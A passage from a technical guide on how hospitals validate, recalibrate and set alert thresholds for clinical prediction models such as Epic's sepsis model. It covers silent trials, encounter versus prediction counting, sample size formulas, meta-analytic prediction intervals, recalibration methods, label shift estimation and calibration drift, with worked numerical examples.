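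A silent trial runs the model on live data without showing its output to clinicians. It catches broken data links, slow or missing inputs and an unexpected number of alerts. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in its silent trial. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two independent sets of silent trial data.

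How long a trial must last depends on how quickly events accumulate. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports monthly results from a six-month trial with 1,052 admissions at a children's hospital. Monthly results can reveal a sudden change in the data, but about 175 admissions a month are too few to measure a small one.

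Silent testing is harder at a hospital that already uses an alert. Wong and colleagues could not run both versions of Epic's sepsis model silently because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. They instead ran the old version in the background after the new one went live. Running the new version in the background first would have prevented its alerts from affecting outcomes, but the old version's alerts could still have affected them.

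### Reporting the results and deciding

The validation report should include a calibration curve with its intercept and slope, and the ratio of observed to expected events. At the proposed threshold, it should give the sensitivity, the positive predictive value, the number of alerts per day, and the net benefit compared with treating everyone and treating no one. If the score is not meant to be a probability, as with Epic's sepsis models, the hospital can plot the event rate at each score instead of calculating a slope.

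The hospital also needs these results for each ward and each important group of patients. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's model silently at three hospitals near Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Their results by age were:

| | Under 34 | 34–69 | Over 69 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 7,647 | 16,485 | 7,808 | 31,951 |
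| Event rate | 0.7% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 3.3% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 59% | 67% | 62% |
| Specificity | 99% | 91% | 68% | 88% |
| PPV | 23% | 16% | 14% | 15% |

Patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of encounters but about 60% of flagged encounters. A ward that mostly treats older patients would therefore have far more alerts than the overall figures suggest, and the model would rank that ward's patients less well. Sensitivity for the youngest group is uncertain because only 54 patients in that group had sepsis.

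The hospital can then adopt the model as it is, adjust the scores or threshold and test again, or reject it. If the inputs are at fault, staff should repair their mapping before adjusting anything else. Van Calster and colleagues warn against simple pass marks such as an AUROC above 0.7 or 0.8, which have no scientific basis.

### Counting encounters or predictions

Sepsis models score each patient many times, so their measured performance depends on whether the analyst counts encounters or individual predictions. Suppose a model scores a patient every hour, sepsis begins at hour 48, and the score is above the threshold at hours 10, 11, 12 and 41. An analyst who counts encounters checks for any alert in the eight hours before sepsis and records one true positive. An analyst who counts predictions checks whether sepsis began within eight hours after each score and records one true positive,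 three false positives and seven false negatives. Sensitivity for this patient is 100% by encounter and 12.5% by prediction.

Tuttle and colleagues counted alerts by encounter and by hourly prediction for the same patients. For the encounter count, they took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or over the whole stay if the patient didn't develop sepsis. This gave about six false alerts for each true one and an AUROC of 0.86. For the prediction count, they took the highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave 24 false alerts for each true one and an AUROC of 0.62.

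Counting by encounter arguably makes the model look better than it is, because this method ignores false alerts that come long before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also had little time to trigger a false alert, since their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis.

Long stays can have the opposite effect, as they probably did in Michigan and Oregon. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) evaluates a model trained on American intensive care data and tested on 40,132 stays in Berlin. Records for patients without sepsis tended to be longer than the pre-onset records for patients with sepsis. Comparing the highest scores over similar lengths of time raised the AUROC by 0.08.

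A model's measured performance also depends on how much time is allowed between an alert and the event. Wong and colleagues kept the thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity when counted by encounter, then counted each prediction separately. When sepsis had to begin within four hours, sensitivity was 25% to 44%, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one true one. When it could begin at any later point in the stay, they would have had to evaluate only four to eight. The hospital should use the shorter period if an alert calls a doctor to the bedside, and the longer one if it puts the patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay.

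Wong and colleagues' AUROCs by prediction were also above 0.62, at 0.75 to 0.85 for a 12-hour period. The health systems they studied had fine-tuned the model, while Tuttle and colleagues tested it without local tuning. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate AUROCs for each hour of the stay, so giving higher scores in the early hours, when sepsis is more common, did not raise the model's average.

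Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it appears. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can silence a later, useful one. But muting also reduces the number of alarms. At 80% sensitivity, four hours of muting reduced the model's alarms in Berlin from 0.55 to 0.14 an hour for each patient without sepsis, or from 264 to 67 a day for 20 such patients. In the American data, the same sensitivity would have produced about 29 a day with muting. Analysts should therefore calculate alert volume with the muting rule the hospital plans to use.

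### How many patients to include

An older rule for external validation is to use a sample with at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more. It comes from work such as Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, which tested six published models on samples of different sizes.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider this only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions are spread. They simulated 100 validations of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the validations. A hospital with only one such sample could easily have concluded that the model was badly calibrated.

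The newer approach starts from the precision the hospital wants, expressed as a standard error (SE). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, give a formula for each measure. For the O:E ratio, with event rate π and the standard error on the logarithmic scale, the number of patients is

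N = (1 − π) / (π × SE²)

For the calibration slope it is

N = A / [SE² × (AC − B²)]

where p is a patient's real risk, L is the log-odds of the predicted risk, and A, B and C are the averages of p(1 − p), L × p(1 − p) and L² × p(1 − p). The hospital has to estimate these averages in advance, from the development study or a small pilot. The formula for the AUROC uses only the expected AUROC and the event rate. Riley and colleagues solved it by trial and error, but *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size when externally validating* (2026) shows that direct solutions exist.

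Riley and colleagues apply the slope formula to the deep vein thrombosis model that Debray and colleagues tested. The event rate is 22%, and the predicted log-odds have a mean of −1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.47. If the model is well calibrated, A is 0.1289, B is −0.1237 and C is 0.2784. The last row of the table shows their result. The other rows apply the same set of formulas to the same model, with an AUROC of 0.79.

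| Measure | Target 95% confidence interval | Patients needed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold, as a share of its maximum | 0.1 either side | about 250 | 55 |
| O:E ratio | 0.82 to 1.22 | 355 | 78 |
| AUROC | 0.74 to 0.84 | 459 | 101 |
| Calibration slope | 0.85 to 1.15 | 1,070 | 235 |
| Calibration slope | 0.90 to 1.10 | 2,407 | 529 |

A hospital that wants to estimate all four measures precisely needs the largest of the four sample sizes, which is usually the one for the calibration slope. With 100 events, it could estimate the AUROC fairly well but the slope only poorly. A validation needs many more patients when events are rare. For a model of heart valve failure with an event rate of 1.8%, Riley and colleagues calculated that validation would require 9,835 patients, about 177 of whom would have the event.

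For an alert with a fixed threshold, sensitivity may matter more than the calibration slope. If a model flags 60 of 100 patients with sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 70%. With 400 sepsis patients and the same sensitivity, the interval would run from about 55% to 65%.

A hospital that mainly wants to know whether to use the model may need fewer patients. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, planned a test of the ISARIC 4C model, which predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, for a new region of the UK. They needed 306 patients to be 90% sure of picking the best policy at a 20% threshold, where the options were using the model, treating everyone or treating no one. Estimating the calibration slope to within about 0.15 with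 the same certainty required 1,181. They settled on 522 because 1,181 would have added little to the expected net benefit. The calculation drew on good results from eight other regions, so 306 may not be enough for a less thoroughly tested model.

### Combining results from several hospitals

Before running its own test, a hospital may find published results from others. Researchers usually combine them with a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that true performance varies between hospitals and estimates both the average and the amount of variation. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval describes where performance at a new hospital is likely to fall:

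average ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of true performance between hospitals and SE is the standard error of the average. With few hospitals, statisticians use a multiplier larger than 1.96.

Suppose the average observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 1 and the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3 between hospitals. If each hospital's own estimate is very precise, ten hospitals give a confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.20 and a prediction interval of 0.54 to 1.85. With 100 hospitals, the confidence interval shrinks to 0.94 to 1.06, but the prediction interval is still 0.55 to 1.81, because adding hospitals makes the estimated average more precise without reducing the variation between hospitals. A buyer who saw only the confidence interval would think the model was well calibrated at almost every hospital.

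Developers with data from several sites can use internal–external cross-validation to estimate how a model will perform at a new site before they release it. They leave out one site, develop the model on the others, test it on the omitted site, and repeat this for every site. They then combine the results and develop the final model on all the data. The developers of the ISARIC 4C model did this with eight regions of the UK, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues used the results to calculate prediction intervals for a ninth. The AUROC was likely to be between 0.75 and 0.78 and the calibration slope between 0.95 and 1.04. Average calibration error, ideally 0, was less certain. Its prediction interval was −0.25 to 0.24, more than twice as wide as its confidence interval of −0.12 to 0.09.

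In London, which the developers had held out, the AUROC was 0.77, the slope 0.96 and the average calibration error 0, all within those prediction intervals. Such intervals are a fair guide only if the new site resembles the ones already tested. Results from eight regions of one national health service are weak evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital in another country, or in patients admitted after vaccination changed the disease.

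### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

TRIPOD+AI (2024) can help a hospital read studies that develop or test prediction models. It is a 27-item reporting checklist that covers both regression and machine learning models. Researchers who follow it should state where and when they collected the data, how they defined the predictors and the outcome, how they determined the sample size and how they handled missing values. They should also describe differences between the development and evaluation data, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

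PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging these studies, with questions about participants and data sources, predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For an evaluation study, readers use it to judge the risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in the study have distorted its results, and applicability, meaning whether the patients, predictors and outcome match their own question. For example, an unbiased study may still not apply to a hospital that defines sepsis differently.

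A study with no external validation can still follow TRIPOD+AI by clearly describing what its researchers did, so a buyer should not treat compliance as evidence that a model works. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* overstates what a reporting checklist can do when it credits reporting guidelines, including TRIPOD+AI, with making external validation essential.

### Does outside evidence still matter?

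Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They cite models of acute kidney injury developed on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested on later patients up to 2012. The AUROC stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. They add that even good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee that a model works at the next one. They also question journals that require an external validation in every development paper, since researchers may choose the one setting where the result looks good. They recommend more validation, at many sites and over time, with a local study before a hospital starts using a model.

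Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, propose that every hospital test a model on its own past data, run it silently, fine-tune it and then repeat the tests at intervals. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, and Youssef and colleagues doubt that such models should transfer at all. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they say, one would have to ask how. Futoma, Simons and colleagues, in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, had already argued that demanding broad generalisability can lead researchers to overlook models that are useful in one place.

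*From bedside to bench* (2026) disagrees, arguing that external validation is essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it, though it agrees that researchers must repeat the validation. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes matching the evidence to the planned use. Local tests and a silent trial may be enough to establish the performance of a model that will run at one institution. Testing across institutions becomes important when others will adopt the model.

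Purely local validation is hardest at small hospitals. A hospital with 20 emergency visits a day, 2% of them involving sepsis, sees about 146 sepsis cases a year. It would need eight months to collect 100 cases and almost three years to collect 400, by which time its patients or laboratory tests may have changed. Past records shorten the wait, but someone still has to check the inputs, review charts and analyse the results. Youssef and colleagues note that even small amounts of local data can help to adapt a model. Such data can reveal a broken input or too many alerts, but they cannot measure the model's calibration precisely.

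Outside evidence is also useful before a hospital has signed a contract or connected the model to its records. The University of Michigan's results for Epic's first sepsis model gave other hospitals reason to be wary without repeating the study themselves. A hospital can combine such evidence with its own data. Sadatsafavi and colleagues question the custom of discarding earlier results once local data arrive. In their example, prior knowledge of the event rate was equivalent to data from 281 local patients.

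Hospitals have good reason to validate a model locally, but less reason to treat this as a replacement for external validation. Results from other hospitals can rule out poor models and show how much performance varies between hospitals, which no single hospital can learn from its own data. They cannot show whether the inputs work locally or how many alerts a given threshold will produce. A small hospital could reasonably rely on outside evidence for the AUROC and calibration slope, which varied little between regions for the ISARIC 4C model, and use its limited local data to estimate the O:E ratio and the number of alerts.

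## Recalibrating a model for a new hospital

If validation shows that a model ranks local patients well but gets their risks wrong, the hospital can often keep the model and correct its output. Corrections range from changing one number to replacing every weight in the model. Larger corrections can fix more kinds of error, but they need outcome data from more local patients. With too little data, the corrected model can predict worse than the original.

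### Methods from least to most change

In the formulas below, L is the log-odds of the risk that the original model predicts. An intercept update adds a constant:

new log-odds = a + L

An analyst estimates the intercept a from local outcomes with a logistic regression that fixes the weight of L at 1, which makes the predicted number of events match the observed number. The standard error of a is about 1/√(N × A), where N is the number of patients and A is the average of p(1 − p) over their risks. For the deep vein thrombosis model, A was 0.129, so 400 patients would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.27, or a factor of 1.3 in the odds either way. The label shift correction has the same form but calculates a from the two hospitals' event rates, so it misses any difference that those rates don't reflect. Neither method helps if predictions are too high for some patients and too low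 for others.

To correct the spread as well, the analyst also estimates a slope:

new log-odds = a + b × L

Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. Suppose local data give a = −1 and b = 0.5. An old score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. Half of that is −0.42, and subtracting 1 gives −1.42, which is a risk of 19%. The same steps turn other scores into these risks:

| Old score | 5% | 12% | 20% | 30% | 80% |
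|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated risk | 8% | 12% | 16% | 19% | 42% |

Scores below 12% were too low and scores above it were too high. If staff want to act at a real risk of 20%, they can reverse the recalibration to find the matching cutoff on the old score. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39. Subtracting the intercept of −1 and dividing by the slope of 0.5 gives −0.77, which is an old score of 32%. Keeping the cutoff at 20% would mean acting at a real risk of 16%.

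The analyst has to estimate the intercept a and the slope b in this formula together. The calibration intercept in a validation report is a different quantity from a, because it assumes a slope of 1. Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept.

Isotonic regression can fit any correction in which risk never falls as the score rises, not only a straight line on the log-odds scale. The algorithm sorts local patients by score. Wherever the event rate falls as the score rises, it pools the neighbouring patients and gives them their joint event rate, repeating until the rate never falls. If five groups of 100 patients, in order of score, have event rates of 2%, 6%, 4%, 15% and 30%, it merges the 6% and 4% groups at 5%. Isotonic regression can correct a model that is accurate up to 20% but too high above that, which a single slope cannot. But it needs far more data, especially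 at high scores, where there are few patients. No threshold can separate the 200 patients who now share a risk of 5%, so a small change in the threshold can add or remove 200 alerts at once.

All these methods need only scores and outcomes. Re-estimating some coefficients also requires the predictors themselves:

new log-odds = a + b × L + c × x

Here x is a predictor whose meaning differs between the hospitals, and c corrects its weight. In the earlier lactate example, a test order was much weaker evidence of sepsis at Hospital B than at Hospital A. A slope of about 0.5, with a suitable intercept, would correct the model whose only predictor was the order. In a model that also used age and blood pressure, that slope would halve their weights too, even if those weights were already correct. Re-estimating only the order's weight avoids this and can improve the ranking of patients. The hospital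 should choose x based on a known difference, such as a new laboratory test, because searching a small sample for differences will mostly find ones due to chance.

A full refit keeps the same predictors but re-estimates every weight from local data. It can correct any error that can be fixed with those predictors, but it discards what the source hospital's data showed about them. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* notes that a full refit is usually not the first choice, because it discards this earlier information and new data sets are often small. Fine-tuning only part of a neural network, as in the Toronto experiments, is a compromise. Refitting can help when there is enough local data. According to the review *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 20-variable model for kidney injury transferred moderately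 well to five Chinese hospitals and improved further when researchers refitted it locally.

### Choosing a method with limited data

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, tested how extensively a model can be updated with samples of different sizes. The model predicted death within 30 days of a heart attack and was developed on 3,339 patients in one trial. They updated it with samples from another trial of 40,830 patients, using from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths, and tested each updated model on other patients. Simple recalibration was preferable to re-estimating the coefficients. They advise re-estimation only for relatively large samples and in combination with shrinkage.

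Shrinkage pulls each re-estimated coefficient back towards its recalibrated value:

final coefficient = recalibrated value + s × (refitted value − recalibrated value)

If s is 0, the hospital keeps the recalibrated model, and if s is 1, it uses the full refit. A common rule of thumb sets s to (χ² − d)/χ², where χ² measures how much better the refitted model fits the local data and d is the number of extra coefficients. If the improvement in fit is due to chance alone, χ² is about equal to d and s is close to 0.

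Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, turned the choice into a fixed sequence of tests. For a model with k coefficients besides the intercept, the analyst fits every version to the local data and then compares the full refit with simpler versions:

1. Compare it with the original model (k + 1 degrees of freedom). If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
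2. Compare it with the intercept update (k degrees of freedom). If the refit is not significantly better, use the intercept update.
3. Compare it with the intercept and slope update (k − 1 degrees of freedom). If the refit is not significantly better, use the intercept and slope. Otherwise use the refit.

In simulations where the original model was correct, the procedure still updated it 5% to 8% of the time, most often in the smallest samples. Testing each method separately against the original model would raise that error rate.

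One of their examples is a model that identifies prostate cancers unlikely to cause harm. Such cancers were present in 20% of the clinical patients used to develop it, compared with 49% of 278 men from a screening programme in Rotterdam. The calibration intercept was 2.58, so the real odds were about 13 times the predicted odds, but the slope was 1.01. The refitted model fitted the data far better than the original (χ² = 326) but not significantly better than the intercept update (χ² = 7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom), so the procedure selected the intercept update. By the rule of thumb, s would be 0.04, which also means almost ignoring the refitted coefficients. Refitting would have made predictions too extreme for new patients, with an expected slope of 0.86, or 0.76 if only the first 100 men had been available.

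*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* summarizes the usual advice as simple updates for small differences between settings and more extensive ones for larger differences. The prostate model shows that the kind of difference matters too, since changing one number was enough even though the two groups of men had very different risks.

In large samples, the tests can support a refit that improves the model very little. Vergouwe and colleagues applied the procedure to a model of serious infection in feverish children, using 2,019 new patients from the same hospital, and it selected a full refit. The refit raised the AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.77, and the original slope of 0.96 needed no correction. A significant result means that some coefficients have probably changed, but a hospital should also check whether the refit changes net benefit at its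 threshold.

### Three models and the updates they need

Three studies published in China in 2026 show different patterns of miscalibration. The table gives each model's results at the new hospital before any update.

| | Kawasaki disease | Aortic repair | Thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event rate at source | 2.4% | 21% | 15.2% |
| Event rate at target | 9.7% | 35% | 14.8% |
| Target patients (events) | 443 (43) | 232 (82) | 122 (18) |
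| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| O:E ratio | 0.21 | – | 0.61 |
| Calibration intercept | – | 1.63 | −0.84 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Update to try first | Intercept | Intercept | Intercept and slope |

Kawasaki disease inflames the blood vessels of young children. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, built a model in Suzhou to predict which children with the disease had medium or giant coronary artery aneurysms, and tested it in Fuzhou. Because these aneurysms were rare, the team resampled the training data until 49% of the records were cases. This made the model's raw scores far too high in both cities.

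Fuzhou's higher event rate brought outcomes closer to the model's inflated scores, although Zhang and colleagues cite it as the cause of the miscalibration there. The average score was similar, roughly 42% in Suzhou and 46% in Fuzhou, but the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio was 0.05 in Suzhou and 0.21 in Fuzhou. A model recalibrated for Suzhou would have predicted far too few aneurysms in Fuzhou.

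Updating the intercept is the natural way to correct for both the resampling and the difference in event rate. In Fuzhou, this raised the O:E ratio to 1.00, as it always does in the patients used to fit the update. The slope stayed at about 0.7, and the model still overestimated risks above 20%. With 43 events, the confidence interval for the original slope (0.35 to 1.09) included 1, so the case for changing it was weak. A hospital that acts at a risk of 10% could update only the intercept, but one that acts at 25% would need more data and probably a slope correction.

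The update could not make the model more informative. It improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (0 or 1), from 0.241 to 0.089. But giving every child in Fuzhou the average risk of 9.7% would have scored slightly better, at 0.088.

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, predicted which patients would stay in hospital for more than 12 days after a repair of the abdominal aorta. At the second hospital, the intercept of 1.63 meant the real odds were about five times the predicted odds. The confidence interval for the slope (0.63 to 1.09) included 1, so updating the intercept is the right first step. The original threshold of 30% corresponded to a real risk of nearly 70% there, and sensitivity fell from 91% to 73%. After an intercept update, a threshold of 30% real risk would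 correspond to a cutoff of about 8% on the old score.

The label shift formula would have corrected too little here, since it gives a factor of only 2.1 for the two event rates. The patients at the second hospital were slightly younger but stayed longer. Hu and colleagues suspect that the hospitals differ in discharge policies, aftercare or referrals.

They chose not to recalibrate, partly because external validation should test the original model. That justifies reporting the original results first, as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* also advises, but it doesn't justify using the uncorrected model. They plan to update the intercept at future hospitals using 50 to 100 patients from each, which may be too few. With 232 patients, the confidence interval for the intercept ran from 0.91 to 2.36, which corresponds to multiplying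 the odds by 2.5 to 11. With 100 patients, the interval would be about 50% wider.

The thyroid cancer model needs a slope correction as well as an intercept update. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model in Nanjing to predict which cancers would resist treatment with radioactive iodine, and tested it in Zhenjiang. The rate of resistance was almost the same in both cities, so a label shift correction would have changed almost nothing, yet the model predicted far too many resistant cancers. Among the 43 patients in its high-risk group, the average predicted risk was 68%, but 37% had resistant cancers. Among 13 patients with predicted risks of around 0.3%, two had resistant cancers. An intercept update alone would lower the predicted risks in both groups, making the underestimate in the second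 group worse.

The calibration slope was already 0.37 in the Nanjing test patients, which points to a fault in the model rather than a difference between the hospitals. The error in the average prediction did differ between hospitals, as the model predicted too few events in Nanjing (O:E 2.13) and too many in Zhenjiang. One likely reason is that 24% of the Zhenjiang patients had a mutation that strongly raises the predicted risk, compared with 2% of the Nanjing test patients.

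Eighteen events are too few to estimate a slope reliably. The developers could instead estimate it from cross-validated predictions for their own training patients and leave each hospital to estimate only the intercept.

### Estimating the event rate without outcomes

A new hospital may have thousands of scores before anyone has established a single outcome. Saerens and colleagues showed how to estimate the local event rate from the scores alone, using an expectation-maximization algorithm. If π_S is the source hospital's event rate and q is the current estimate for the target, the algorithm works as follows:

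1. Start with q = π_S.
2. Use the label shift formula to correct each patient's score for an event rate of q.
3. Average the corrected risks to get a new q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

Suppose a model is well calibrated at a source hospital with an event rate of 10% and gives only two scores, 40% and 4%. At the target hospital, 12.5% of patients score 40% and the rest score 4%. The average score there is 8.5%, which becomes the first new estimate of the event rate. The next two estimates are 7.4% and 6.6%, and they eventually settle at 2.5%. Under label shift, 2.5% is the target hospital's true event rate, and patients who score 40% have a real risk of 13%.

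But the same scores could come from covariate shift. If patients who score 40% do have a 40% risk at the target hospital but are less common there, the event rate is 8.5% and the original scores need no correction. The algorithm would still estimate 2.5%, because it has no outcome data to distinguish the two cases. A difference in test ordering can cause an even larger error. In the lactate example, Hospital B ordered the test for 80% of all its patients, slightly more than the share of sepsis patients for whom Hospital A ordered it. Applied to Hospital A's model, the algorithm would estimate a sepsis rate of 100% at Hospital B, where the actual rate was 7.6%.

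Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three medical data sets, with neural networks trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases. The true event rate in the test data was 20%, and the estimates were 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disease. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 67% to 76% for diabetes and from 68% to 76% for liver disease, but by less than one percentage point for breast cancer. They created the lower event rate by removing cases at random, which guarantees label shift. These results therefore show how well the method works when its main assumption holds.

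They also proposed a likelihood ratio test of whether the event rate has changed, because an unnecessary correction can reduce accuracy. In their simulations, the test was significant in all ten runs at every event rate that differed from the training data, and in none when the rate was the same. However, covariate shift can also produce a significant result, so such a result is not evidence of label shift.

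The method also depends on good calibration at the source hospital. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must be reasonably accurate. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) recommends first recalibrating the model on held-out source patients with a method that corrects the average as well as the spread, which for a yes-or-no outcome is Platt scaling. It also sets π_S to the average recalibrated score instead of the recorded event rate. Otherwise, if the model's scores were too high on average, the method would estimate a higher event rate even at the source hospital. On image data sets that included photographs of diabetic eye disease, the algorithm with these steps did as well as or better than newer methods that require retraining.

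The estimate is most useful to a hospital as a provisional figure for a diagnostic model whose inputs are symptoms or images. The hospital can check it by reviewing even a modest sample of charts.

### Ranking and subgroups

Like the label shift correction, recalibration with any increasing function cannot raise the AUROC. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly by creating ties, but it never moves a patient above someone with a higher original score. If the model misses patients with sepsis because it scores them below patients without sepsis, it needs new weights or new predictors.

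Recalibration can also make predictions worse for some patients. In the earlier example, a model predicted a 10% risk for all age groups, but the real risk was 20% for patients over 85, who made up a fifth of the target hospital's patients. An intercept update would raise everyone's predicted risk to 12%, which matches the hospital's average. But the model would now overestimate risk for younger patients, whose predictions had been correct, and a 15% threshold would still flag none of the older ones. Re-estimating the effect of age would correct both errors.

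A model with a high overall AUROC may still rank patients poorly within some groups. In Zhenjiang, the thyroid model's AUROC was 0.95 for patients with a common mutation in the BRAF gene and 0.34, worse than chance, for those without it. Only 12 patients lacked the mutation, so the lower figure may be due to chance. If the poor ranking is real, no recalibration of the overall score could correct it.

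### Calibration drift

A correction fitted to this year's patients can be wrong in a few years. Van Calster and colleagues write that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an implicit one. In a 2017 study, Davis and colleagues found that models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals came to overestimate risk. Logistic regression, random forests and neural networks all drifted, so using a more flexible type of model did not prevent the problem. As the rate of kidney injury fell, patients also became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

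A single correction can quickly become outdated. Suppose a hospital had scaled down every risk predicted by EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, to match the death rate in 2001 and never updated the correction. By 2011, its predictions would have averaged about 5.6%, twice the actual death rate.

A model can be checked often without being changed every time. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied the closed testing procedure 24 times, once every three months. The procedure kept the current model 12 times, updated the intercept three times, updated the intercept and slope four times, and refitted the model five times. When applied every two years, it kept the model once, updated the intercept once, and refitted the model once.

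Once an alert is live, each calibration check also has to account for the events that staff prevented because of the alert. Otherwise, recalibration may lower the scores of the patients the alert is helping.

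## Choosing the threshold at the new hospital

The safest approach is to recalibrate the model on one group of local patients, choose the threshold on the same group or a second one, and then test the result on patients not used in either step. The first two steps can use past records, and the last can use the silent trial. If the team changes the threshold after a poor test result, the test patients' data have influenced the choice, so the new threshold needs to be tested on different patients.

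A team that picks its threshold by sensitivity or number of alerts can skip recalibration and use the original scores, because recalibrating with an increasing function doesn't change the order of patients. If a team instead keeps a harm–benefit threshold, it can skip the search for a cutoff and needs only two samples, one for recalibration and one for testing.

### Why reusing patients flatters the result

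The threshold that performs best in a sample does so partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the next patients. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect for a nine-question depression questionnaire. They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies as the whole population, in which the Youden index was highest at a cutoff of 8 points. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and found the best cutoff in each sample. The table shows the average difference between the measured sensitivity and the population's sensitivity at a cutoff of 8.

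| Participants in each sample | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's own best cutoff | +6.4 points | +4.9 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| Cutoff of 8, fixed in advance | −0.8 points | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 and from 5 to 11 in samples of 1,000, although every sample came from the same population.

A hospital with too few events to split its data can use bootstrapping, which Levis and colleagues also suggest. An analyst repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold, on many random resamples of the patients, and uses them to estimate how much the original result overstates the model's performance.

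### Steps for each kind of threshold

To keep a harm–benefit threshold, the hospital first asks its own clinicians whether they agree with the trade-off it implies. It then recalibrates the model and raises an alert when the recalibrated risk reaches the threshold, or when the original score reaches the matching cutoff. Using held-out patients, the hospital should check that those with predicted risks near the threshold have the event about as often as predicted.

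To meet a sensitivity target, an analyst ranks the local patients who had the event by the highest score each reached while there was still time to act. If there are 40 such patients, the cutoff for 80% sensitivity is the 32nd highest score. The analyst then counts the patients without the event who also reach that score, which gives the PPV and the number of alerts.

To set a threshold that fits an alert budget, the analyst runs the model on all recent patients, applies the muting rule and finds the score that produces the permitted number of alerts. This doesn't require outcome data, so a hospital can do it within weeks. The hospital should specify whether the budget is for an average day or a busy one. If alerts arrive independently at an average of six a day, there will be ten or more on about one day in 12.

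### When the routes disagree

Suppose a hospital scores 100 patients a day and 3% of them have the event. Over 100 days it collects data on 10,000 patients, 300 with the event, and recalibrates the model. Clinicians think a response is worthwhile once the risk reaches 10%, a quality committee wants 80% sensitivity, and the response nurse has time for two alerts a day. The last row gives net benefit at the clinicians' 10% threshold, where each false alert subtracts one ninth of what a true alert adds.

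| Cutoff (recalibrated risk) | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per day | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 27% | 45% | 64% | 80% |
| PPV | 40% | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| Net benefit, in true positives per 10,000 patients | 67 | 84 | 58 | −67 |

The clinicians' trade-off gives a cutoff of 10%, the committee's target gives 2%, and the nurse's workload gives 20%. At 2%, the nurse would get 15 times as many alerts as they have time for, and by the clinicians' trade-off, patients would be better off with no alert. If the committee insists on its 80% target, it is in effect judging one true alert to be worth 49 false ones for patients at the cutoff. That could be reasonable if the response took less work, such as repeating vital signs instead of sending the nurse. Otherwise, the hospital needs a better model or a lower target.

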